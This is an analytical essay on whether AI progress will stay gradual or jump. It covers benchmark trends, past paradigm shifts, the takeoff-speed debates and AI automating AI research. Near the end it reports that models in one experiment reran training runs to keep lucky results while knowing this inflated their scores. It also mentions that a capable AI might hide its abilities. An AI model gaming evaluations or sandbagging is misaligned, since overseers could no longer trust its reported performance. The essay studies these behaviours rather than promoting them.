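On the separate lines, the arrival of reasoning models produced a jump of 4.7 points, equal to 0.7 years of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line was 18.2 points above where the old line would have been, a lead of 2.8 years. About three quarters of that lead came from faster progress after the jump, and the rest from the jump itself. AlexNet's effect on ImageNet was also a jump followed by faster progress.

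The full version of o1, released in December 2024, was more years ahead of the earlier trend than any other release. It scored 142.7, when the trend line for non-reasoning models was at 134.3, a lead of 1.3 years. If we use the faster pace of 2024 as the baseline, the lead shrinks to about half a year. A line drawn through the record scores up to September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated those of the following year.

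In the extended data, GPT-4 scored only 7.2 points above GPT-3.5, which came out a year earlier. That gain is no faster than the average pace before the break, though the uncertainty range around both scores is about 18 points wide, so the data don't rule out a real jump. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while later leaders have lasted a median of seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Its long lead is better evidence of how slowly rivals caught up than of a discontinuity.

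The most recent candidate is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that it had set a record of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. That five-point gap is about four months of progress at the current rate. GPT-6 Astra was already out in September, so subtracting the time between the two releases leaves a discontinuity of less than three months.

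Fable 5.2 looks a little more unusual against the trend line. The line fitted to data up to June 2026 predicted a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. The new score is at the very top of that range and about five months ahead of the line. But Lee's earlier article gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, not 169. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results can change earlier scores. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar upward shift, half its lead over the line disappears.

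OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the index within days (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Two companies reaching the same level almost together suggests a faster general pace more than a discovery by one of them. The website Globaia also reports that METR, using Anthropic's own version of the index, estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at the company had about doubled. But one or two record scores can't establish a second break, and the public index had stayed close to a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026.

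### How a break can appear without a new method

Higher spending would raise the index even if methods stayed the same, because the index ignores cost. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, ability rose with the logarithm of training compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, which differ mainly in size and training compute. Converted to index points, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 9 points. To raise the rate from 6 points a year to 14 through training compute alone, companies would have had to increase its growth about sevenfold, on top of the roughly fourfold yearly growth already under way. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations makes this unlikely. The estimate is loose because the three families disagree, and it leaves out the compute a model uses while answering. Reasoning models use much more of that, and Epoch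 AI lists it among several changes that arrived within the same few months and can't be separated cleanly.

The choice of tests is a more serious problem. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best where a program can check the answer. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration all emphasise programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in the trend. The speed-up is therefore well supported for tasks with checkable answers, but it has largely not been measured on other tasks.

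A change in the mix of tests can also look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose models steadily gain 12 points a year in mathematics and 4 in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 8 points a year. If the other tests then saturate and mathematics comes to supply three quarters of the weight, the index rises by 10 points a year, which is 25% faster even though neither underlying rate has changed. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves has a related effect in Epoch AI's method, because the same questions then count twice.

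A test for a break can also make frequent releases look like fast progress, because a company that releases a model every month sets more records than one that waits a year. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing lines between successive records and comparing the curves day by day, and its main conclusions held.

### Why the index can't reach the earlier transitions

The public index includes no model released before 2023. Epoch AI's extended version starts in December 2021, because 2019 and 2020 had only two usable data points. AlexNet, the transformer and both of the main transitions are outside even the extended range.

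The method requires systems that have taken several of the same tests, but most earlier programs did only one job. Deep Blue played chess and Candide translated French, for example, but neither could do the other's task. Without a system that did both, we could add 50 points to the ability of every chess program and the difficulty of every chess test without changing any predicted score, so we could not tell from the data which field was ahead. The symbolic period also has hardly any shared tests.

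A rougher index would have to start with one scale for each field. In speech recognition, that would mean finding systems that NIST or the researchers had scored on two successive tasks, such as read newspaper articles and telephone calls, and using their scores to work out how much harder one task is than the other. Where no such results survive, someone could rebuild old systems from their published descriptions, as Karpathy did with LeCun's 1989 network, and run them on several test collections. The index could then compare changes in the rate of progress between fields as ratios, without assuming that a point in chess equals a point in translation.

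Human scores could also link benchmarks, because people can take almost any test. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, already puts human results on a scale with AI models, but it uses four separate skills because some tests are trivial for people and hard for machines. Translation would be the best test case for the first transition, since DARPA's evaluations of Candide and Systran also scored human translators. Those evaluations cover only about three years, though, so measuring the trend before the change would require running Systran's versions from the 1970s and 1980s on the same texts.

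## What past transitions imply about a sudden jump to advanced AI

The argument that advanced AI will arrive gradually, as past shifts did, has three premises: earlier changes of method each brought only a few years of progress when they arrived, the next one will be about the same size, and a change of that size would give people time to notice and respond. The available measurements support the first premise. AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the earlier trend, neural translation about two, and the first reasoning models less than one. People who expect a sudden jump mostly doubt that the next shift will resemble these. Some also doubt that smooth progress would give much warning.

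### Many small advances or a few large ones

Robin Hanson has long argued that progress in AI will stay gradual because progress is gradual nearly everywhere. In Overcoming Bias' *How Different AGI Software*, he accepts that one innovation can sometimes make a big difference to a firm's product, but argues that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that most of those come from detailed practice rather than targeted research. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he added that a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works well, which spreads out its effect. The transformer fits this description, since some LSTM translation systems had already used its central operation.

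Grace's figures only partly support Hanson's view. Large, robust jumps were rare in her data, but they still made up 14% of the progress in an average trend.

Lumpiness has a large effect on the chance of an early surprise. Hanson's example was an expected wait of two centuries. If a single discovery would deliver advanced AI and could come at any time, there is about a half-percent chance of it next year, which he thought high enough to justify preparing now. If many discoveries have to come one after another, an early arrival is much less likely. Suppose k discoveries are needed, each with the same expected wait, and the expected total is M years. The chance of finishing within T years is the chance that a Poisson variable with mean kT/M is at least k. For the next five years this gives:

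| Discoveries still needed | Expected wait of 200 years | Expected wait of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.007% | 4% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.03% |

Hanson told AI Impacts that advanced AI was at least a century away, and progress since 2019 has made that look far too long. His point about lumpiness still holds with a shorter forecast, as the last column shows, but it then rules out much less. The argument also requires knowing roughly how many discoveries remain. If that number could be one or ten, the smoothness of past progress doesn't rule out an early arrival.

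### AlphaGo Zero as evidence

In October 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. An earlier version used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and learned partly from expert games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips and passed the best human players after three days of training.

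In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view of "foom", a nickname for an AI's sudden rise far beyond everyone else's abilities. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components to matter more than a system's basic design, so that no single laboratory could get far ahead. But DeepMind threw out centuries of human Go knowledge and its program improved. In about two years, Go programs also went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself.

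Hanson replied that one large research gain, like one big earthquake, should barely change anyone's estimate of how often such large events occur. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also told AI Impacts that AlphaGo did look like a lump, but one in line with the previous 70 years of computing.

A surprising jump in one area of AI is stronger evidence that progress is lumpy if we chose that area before the jump happened. Suppose we start with a 20% belief that AI is unusually lumpy, and that a surprise like AlphaGo Zero has a 90% chance of occurring somewhere in AI within twenty years if the field is lumpy and a 50% chance if it is ordinary. Seeing one such surprise raises our belief to 31%, and a second, independent one raises it to 45%. If we had instead named Go in advance, and the chances of a surprise in that one game were 20% and 5%, a single surprise would raise our belief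 from 20% to 50%. AlphaGo Zero falls somewhere between these cases, because Go had been a well-known challenge for AI for decades, but so had chess, where the top rating stayed on trend while programming methods changed.

One explanation for the difference between the two games is that computer Go had little funding before DeepMind arrived, so a large team with good hardware could make several years of improvements at once. Companies now compete hard to make general AI systems more useful, so fewer such gains remain. Go also has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice games. Yudkowsky granted this, but pointed out that people needed centuries to learn the game under the same rules.

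He also complained that Hanson's position was hard to test before it was too late, because Hanson could always say that existing systems were narrow and that general ones would behave differently. Hanson answered with his citation test, which nobody has run in the form he proposed.

### Whether a weaker version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues mainly that before people can build something impressive, they can usually build a slightly worse version that is already useful. On this view, we should see an AI that changes the world a great deal before we see one that transforms it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the long argument that followed the essay.

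Yudkowsky replies that a slightly worse version of something can have almost no effect. No slightly weaker nuclear bomb gave warning of the one dropped on Hiroshima, and chimpanzees gave little warning of humans. The number of neurons increased roughly fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

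Christiano thinks evolution is a poor guide here because it was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make their descendants much better at both. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, and they will adopt any easy change that makes a product ten times better as soon as they find it. Yudkowsky answers that evolution wasn't selecting early humans for nuclear engineering either, but abilities that had evolved for chipping stone and outwitting neighbours proved general enough for it. If some designs open up many skills at once, a company could come across one.

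AI's own transitions seem a better guide than analogies to apes or bombs. They support Christiano's view that weaker versions come first. In three of the four transitions in speech and translation, the new method's first success did not beat the best existing system outright. They also support Yudkowsky's view that the weaker versions do little, though less strongly. The public got no use from the translation network of 2014. Two years later, a much better one was handling more than a third of Google Translate's requests, which researchers who had read the 2014 paper had some warning of but people who only used the website did not.

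### Fast growth without a discontinuity

Christiano predicted that advanced AI would arrive gradually, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and even this gradual arrival would bring faster growth than any in history.

A comment in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little it would take to miss that mark. Suppose AI output can substitute fully for human output. Call human output 1 and hold it constant, and let AI output A grow by a factor of g each year. Total output first doubles within a year when

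1 + gA = 2(1 + A), so A = 1/(g − 2).

We can then work out how much total output had grown over the four years before that.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output in the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 2.9-fold |
| 3-fold | 1 | 2.0-fold |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 0.125 | 1.1-fold |

If AI output grows less than about threefold a year, the four-year doubling of the world economy comes before the one-year doubling, as Christiano predicted. If it grows faster, the economy goes almost directly from normal growth to doubling in a year. In the last row, AI output grows at a constant rate, without a jump, but people who watch only total output see very little until the final year.

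Even steady progress in AI can have abrupt effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still dangerous. Tom Davidson's model, which it reviews, predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Christiano himself gave the fast outcome a 30% chance in 2018 and later raised that to 40–50%.

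Slow adoption could shorten the warning further. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep much useful AI out of the economy, so economic output would stay flat while the technology improves. The history of adoption partly supports this, since companies have tried AI far more often than they have come to depend on it. Output statistics would then give little warning, and benchmark scores would give more. He adds that a sufficiently capable AI might hide its abilities, which no earlier method could do. Benchmarks would then be unreliable too.

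### A method that is useless until it is nearly finished

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn like the brain, has made the most detailed recent case for a jump. He argued in 2025 that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at working things out in nearly every field. He expects a different kind of AI to get there, probably in 5 to 25 years. As proof that such an AI is possible, he cites the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. He thinks the algorithm must be fairly simple because the instructions for building it fit in a small part of the genome.

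Byrnes argues that brain-like AI would arrive suddenly. He says language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, so even a mediocre one can repeat a lot of human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Until it could do that well, language models would outperform it at everything, and it would attract little money or attention. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work that language models can't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Byrnes guesses that going from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. A single training run might even be enough.

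He also expects training such a system to take very little compute, perhaps a single gaming graphics processor, or about a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. If so, tens of thousands of groups could do it.

In Byrnes's scenario, a new AI method improves steadily but overtakes language models only once it becomes useful enough, just as airplanes gained range steadily but could compete with ocean liners only once they could cross the Atlantic. A threshold of this kind is the only mechanism in the historical record that reliably turns steady progress into a jump, so we can't dismiss the scenario just because progress on AI benchmarks has mostly been smooth. A benchmark of leading systems would not include the new method until it had overtaken them.

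Critics have replied, among other things, that a weaker version of the new method would probably be useful in combination with language models, and would then raise the existing trend gradually. Deep networks entered speech recognition this way, replacing one part of a hidden Markov model. Byrnes doubts that the new method could be introduced like this. He thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is the part that matters, that AI researchers already know about the brain's other useful tricks, and that training a brain-like system to imitate text would hold it back.

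A second objection is that a simple idea can still take years to get right. Someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet getting from the first models to today's took many years of work. The critic who made this point also expects the first working version of a brain-like method to be very inefficient and says it might need a thousand times the compute of a human brain. It would therefore first appear on a large cluster, where others would notice it, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

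Byrnes and the critic also disagree about AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from scratch. Byrnes points out that it took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond. The critic notes that programs in general took many years to pass through the human range in both games. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. A developer with a large idle cluster might manage that in weeks, but one already using all available compute would need years.

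Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that help right away, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. On this view, researchers should find useful partial versions too. But they may not find the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece, in an arbitrary order, may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

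These exchanges leave Byrnes's scenario possible but poorly supported. It depends on partial versions being nearly worthless, but partial versions of past AI methods were useful. Neural networks read handwritten digits and helped statistical translation systems long before they became the dominant method in either field. The critic sees about a 10% chance of a sudden advance equal to at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance before superintelligence. He gives a small team about a 3% chance of getting there in under two weeks with a few dozen chips. He thinks many people who work on AI safety underrate the possibility of a sudden advance.

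### How long until the next shift

Even if advanced AI needs a new method, that method might not be far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, posted on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the wait from the timing of past big advances. He lists neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024.

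He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which says that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. We can derive it by assuming that we live at a random moment between one big advance and the next. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If t years have passed and s remain, that share is t/(t + s), and

P(more than s further years) = t / (t + s).

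If the last advance came t years ago, the chance of waiting more than s years for the next is t/(t + s). The median wait is therefore t, and there is a 25% chance that the next advance comes within t/3 years. Nine years after the transformer, the median wait for another advance of that size is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Sixteen years after deep learning, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of an advance within a little over five. Alexander concludes that people who think advanced AI needs a new paradigm should still give a 25% chance that the paradigm will be invented within three to five years.

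The formula is simple, and nearly everything depends on which earlier advance we put into it.

| Most recent advance that counts as large enough | Years before 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 4.7 years | 14 years |
| Deep learning, dated to 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
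| Deep learning, dated to 2006 | 20 | 6.7 years | 20 years |
| Rise of statistical language processing, 1988 | 38 | 12.7 years | 38 years |

Alexander's list traces the ancestors of today's chatbots, so it skips the period of statistical learning, even though the move from rules to statistics is one of only two shifts that changed most of the field. Because it includes only ancestors, it also omits dead ends such as expert systems, which in 1985 seemed just as important as the work that turned out to matter.

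The rule would have predicted badly at some points in this history. In late 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a 1 in 43 chance, or about 2%, that the next big advance would come within a year. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of another equally large advance by 2026, and by his account none has come. We chose these dates to make the rule look bad, one long after an advance and one soon after. But the rule assumes that it is applied at a random moment, and that assumption is least believable at times like these, when we know something about what researchers are doing.

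We get different answers from the same list if we use a model in which big advances come at random at a constant average rate. In that model, the chance of another advance reaches 25% after 0.29 times the average gap between them. The list has two advances at least as large as the transformer between 1967 and 2026, or about one every 30 years, which gives a wait of 8.5 years. If we start counting in 2010, there has been one in 16 years, which gives 4.6 years. With only two events, we can't tell which model is better or whether the rate is changing.

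Alexander thinks the true wait is shorter than Lindy's law suggests. Later discoveries may be harder, but the number of researchers has grown very quickly, and AI systems could add to it. He says such growth usually keeps the time between advances about constant. He may be right, but the Lindy calculation does not account for this. A 25% chance of a new paradigm also would not be a 25% chance of advanced AI, because the new method would have to be the one that was missing, and past shifts have usually revealed further problems.

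### What larger budgets change

The transformer appeared in 2017. ChatGPT, the first hugely popular product built on it, came out five years later. Alexander attributes most of that time to building up compute. A company that found a new method in 2030 would already have the chips, so the same growth could take months.

The scale at which a new method is first tested matters more when the method's advantage grows with compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, a thousandfold rise in compute from 2023 levels would bring the transformer's advantage over the LSTM to a factor of about 2,500. The field gained that advantage gradually, as budgets grew. If someone now found a method that beat the transformer by as much as the transformer beats the LSTM, and tested it at full scale straight away, the field would gain the whole factor of 2,500 at once.

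Measured in years of progress, this is still modest. If compute grows about fourfold a year and algorithms improve about sixfold, effective compute grows roughly 25-fold, and the jump is worth

ln(2,500) / ln(25) = 7.82 / 3.22 ≈ 2.4 years.

That is close to the 3.1 years we get for the transformer in 2017 from compute growth alone, because the larger gain and the faster pace of the field roughly cancel out. The calculation extrapolates the LSTM curves far beyond any experiment, so it can give only a rough size. But a year now brings far more progress than a year did in 2012. On Epoch AI's index, 2.4 years at the recent rate is about 34 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

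A company might also be slow to use its chips this way. It would have to commit to a very expensive training run based on small experiments, which understate the benefits of methods of this kind. Existing chips and software suit transformers, so if the new method needed different hardware, the company would have to wait for it.

Alexander gives another reason to expect continuity. He says new paradigms in the past let progress continue after the old method had stopped benefiting from scale. In his view, as long as language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk replacing them. If progress stalls, he expects companies to try the alternatives already available, and progress to resume at about the old pace after a few months of confusion. Speech recognition fits this account well, since deep learning ended a stall without bringing the error rate below the older trend. ImageNet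 doesn't, because progress became several times as fast after 2012.

### AI systems in the research itself

No earlier AI method did much to help researchers find its successor. Researchers didn't use expert systems to invent statistical translation, for example. But language models now write code, run experiments and analyse results at the companies that build them, so a better model can speed up work on the next one.

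Christiano expects this feedback to grow gradually too, because before an AI that is excellent at improving AI there will be a mediocre one. A standard formula for partly automated work shows what gradual means here. If AI does a share p of the research k times as fast as people, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

If automated work is done ten times as fast (k = 10), automating half of the work makes research 1.8 times as fast, automating 80% makes it 3.6 times as fast, automating 95% makes it 6.9 times as fast, and automating all of it makes it 10 times as fast. More than half of the total gain comes from the last fifth of the work. Steady progress in automation would therefore produce a late, steep rise in the speed of research, and the timing of that rise would depend on when the tasks that are hardest to automate are automated.

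Anthropic stated in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. By that account, the paradigm shifts themselves are still left to people. The percentage can also mislead, because choosing a setting for one experiment counts as much as choosing to abandon a method. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI said that the rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and with more available compute. Compute and hard-to-automate tasks could still limit progress.

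Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, directly tested whether models can invent a training method. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access.

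Neither model came close. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and the part that followed the rules achieved 15% at equal training time. Even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky results, although they had recognised in their notes that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers had to check everything by hand, which removes part of the benefit of automation.

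Newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training, so testing them could no longer show whether they would have invented it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original paper's results. These models still had difficulty implementing a known idea, as well as coming up with a new one.

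The experiment covers one technique, and the models tested are some months behind the best systems because they must not have seen the answer. Owen and Bye also say that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. But SDPO is an ordinary research advance, much smaller than the transformer, and a model that can't match it in 3,000 hours is unlikely to produce a new paradigm unaided. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate study and attributes this to the agents' lack of creativity and judgement. It adds that compute limits and the need for real-world data could slow progress even if training removes those weaknesses.

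Models do better when the goal is a number that a program can check. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People made one of the deepest contributions, a new training procedure called Muon that cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. More recently, contestants credited AI systems with help on four improvements. Separately, an AI method made a program used in protein prediction over 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set that task said the AI method's strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better".

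If this pattern continues, AI will speed up small advances, which Hanson considers most of progress, before it produces large ones. That would make the current paradigm improve faster and could also bring the next one closer, since people could test new ideas sooner. The evidence on how fast this is happening is weaker. In June, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied partly on the long-term trend and on scores from OpenAI because it did not consider its own measurement robust. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure, and a gradual rise gives useful warning only while people can measure it.
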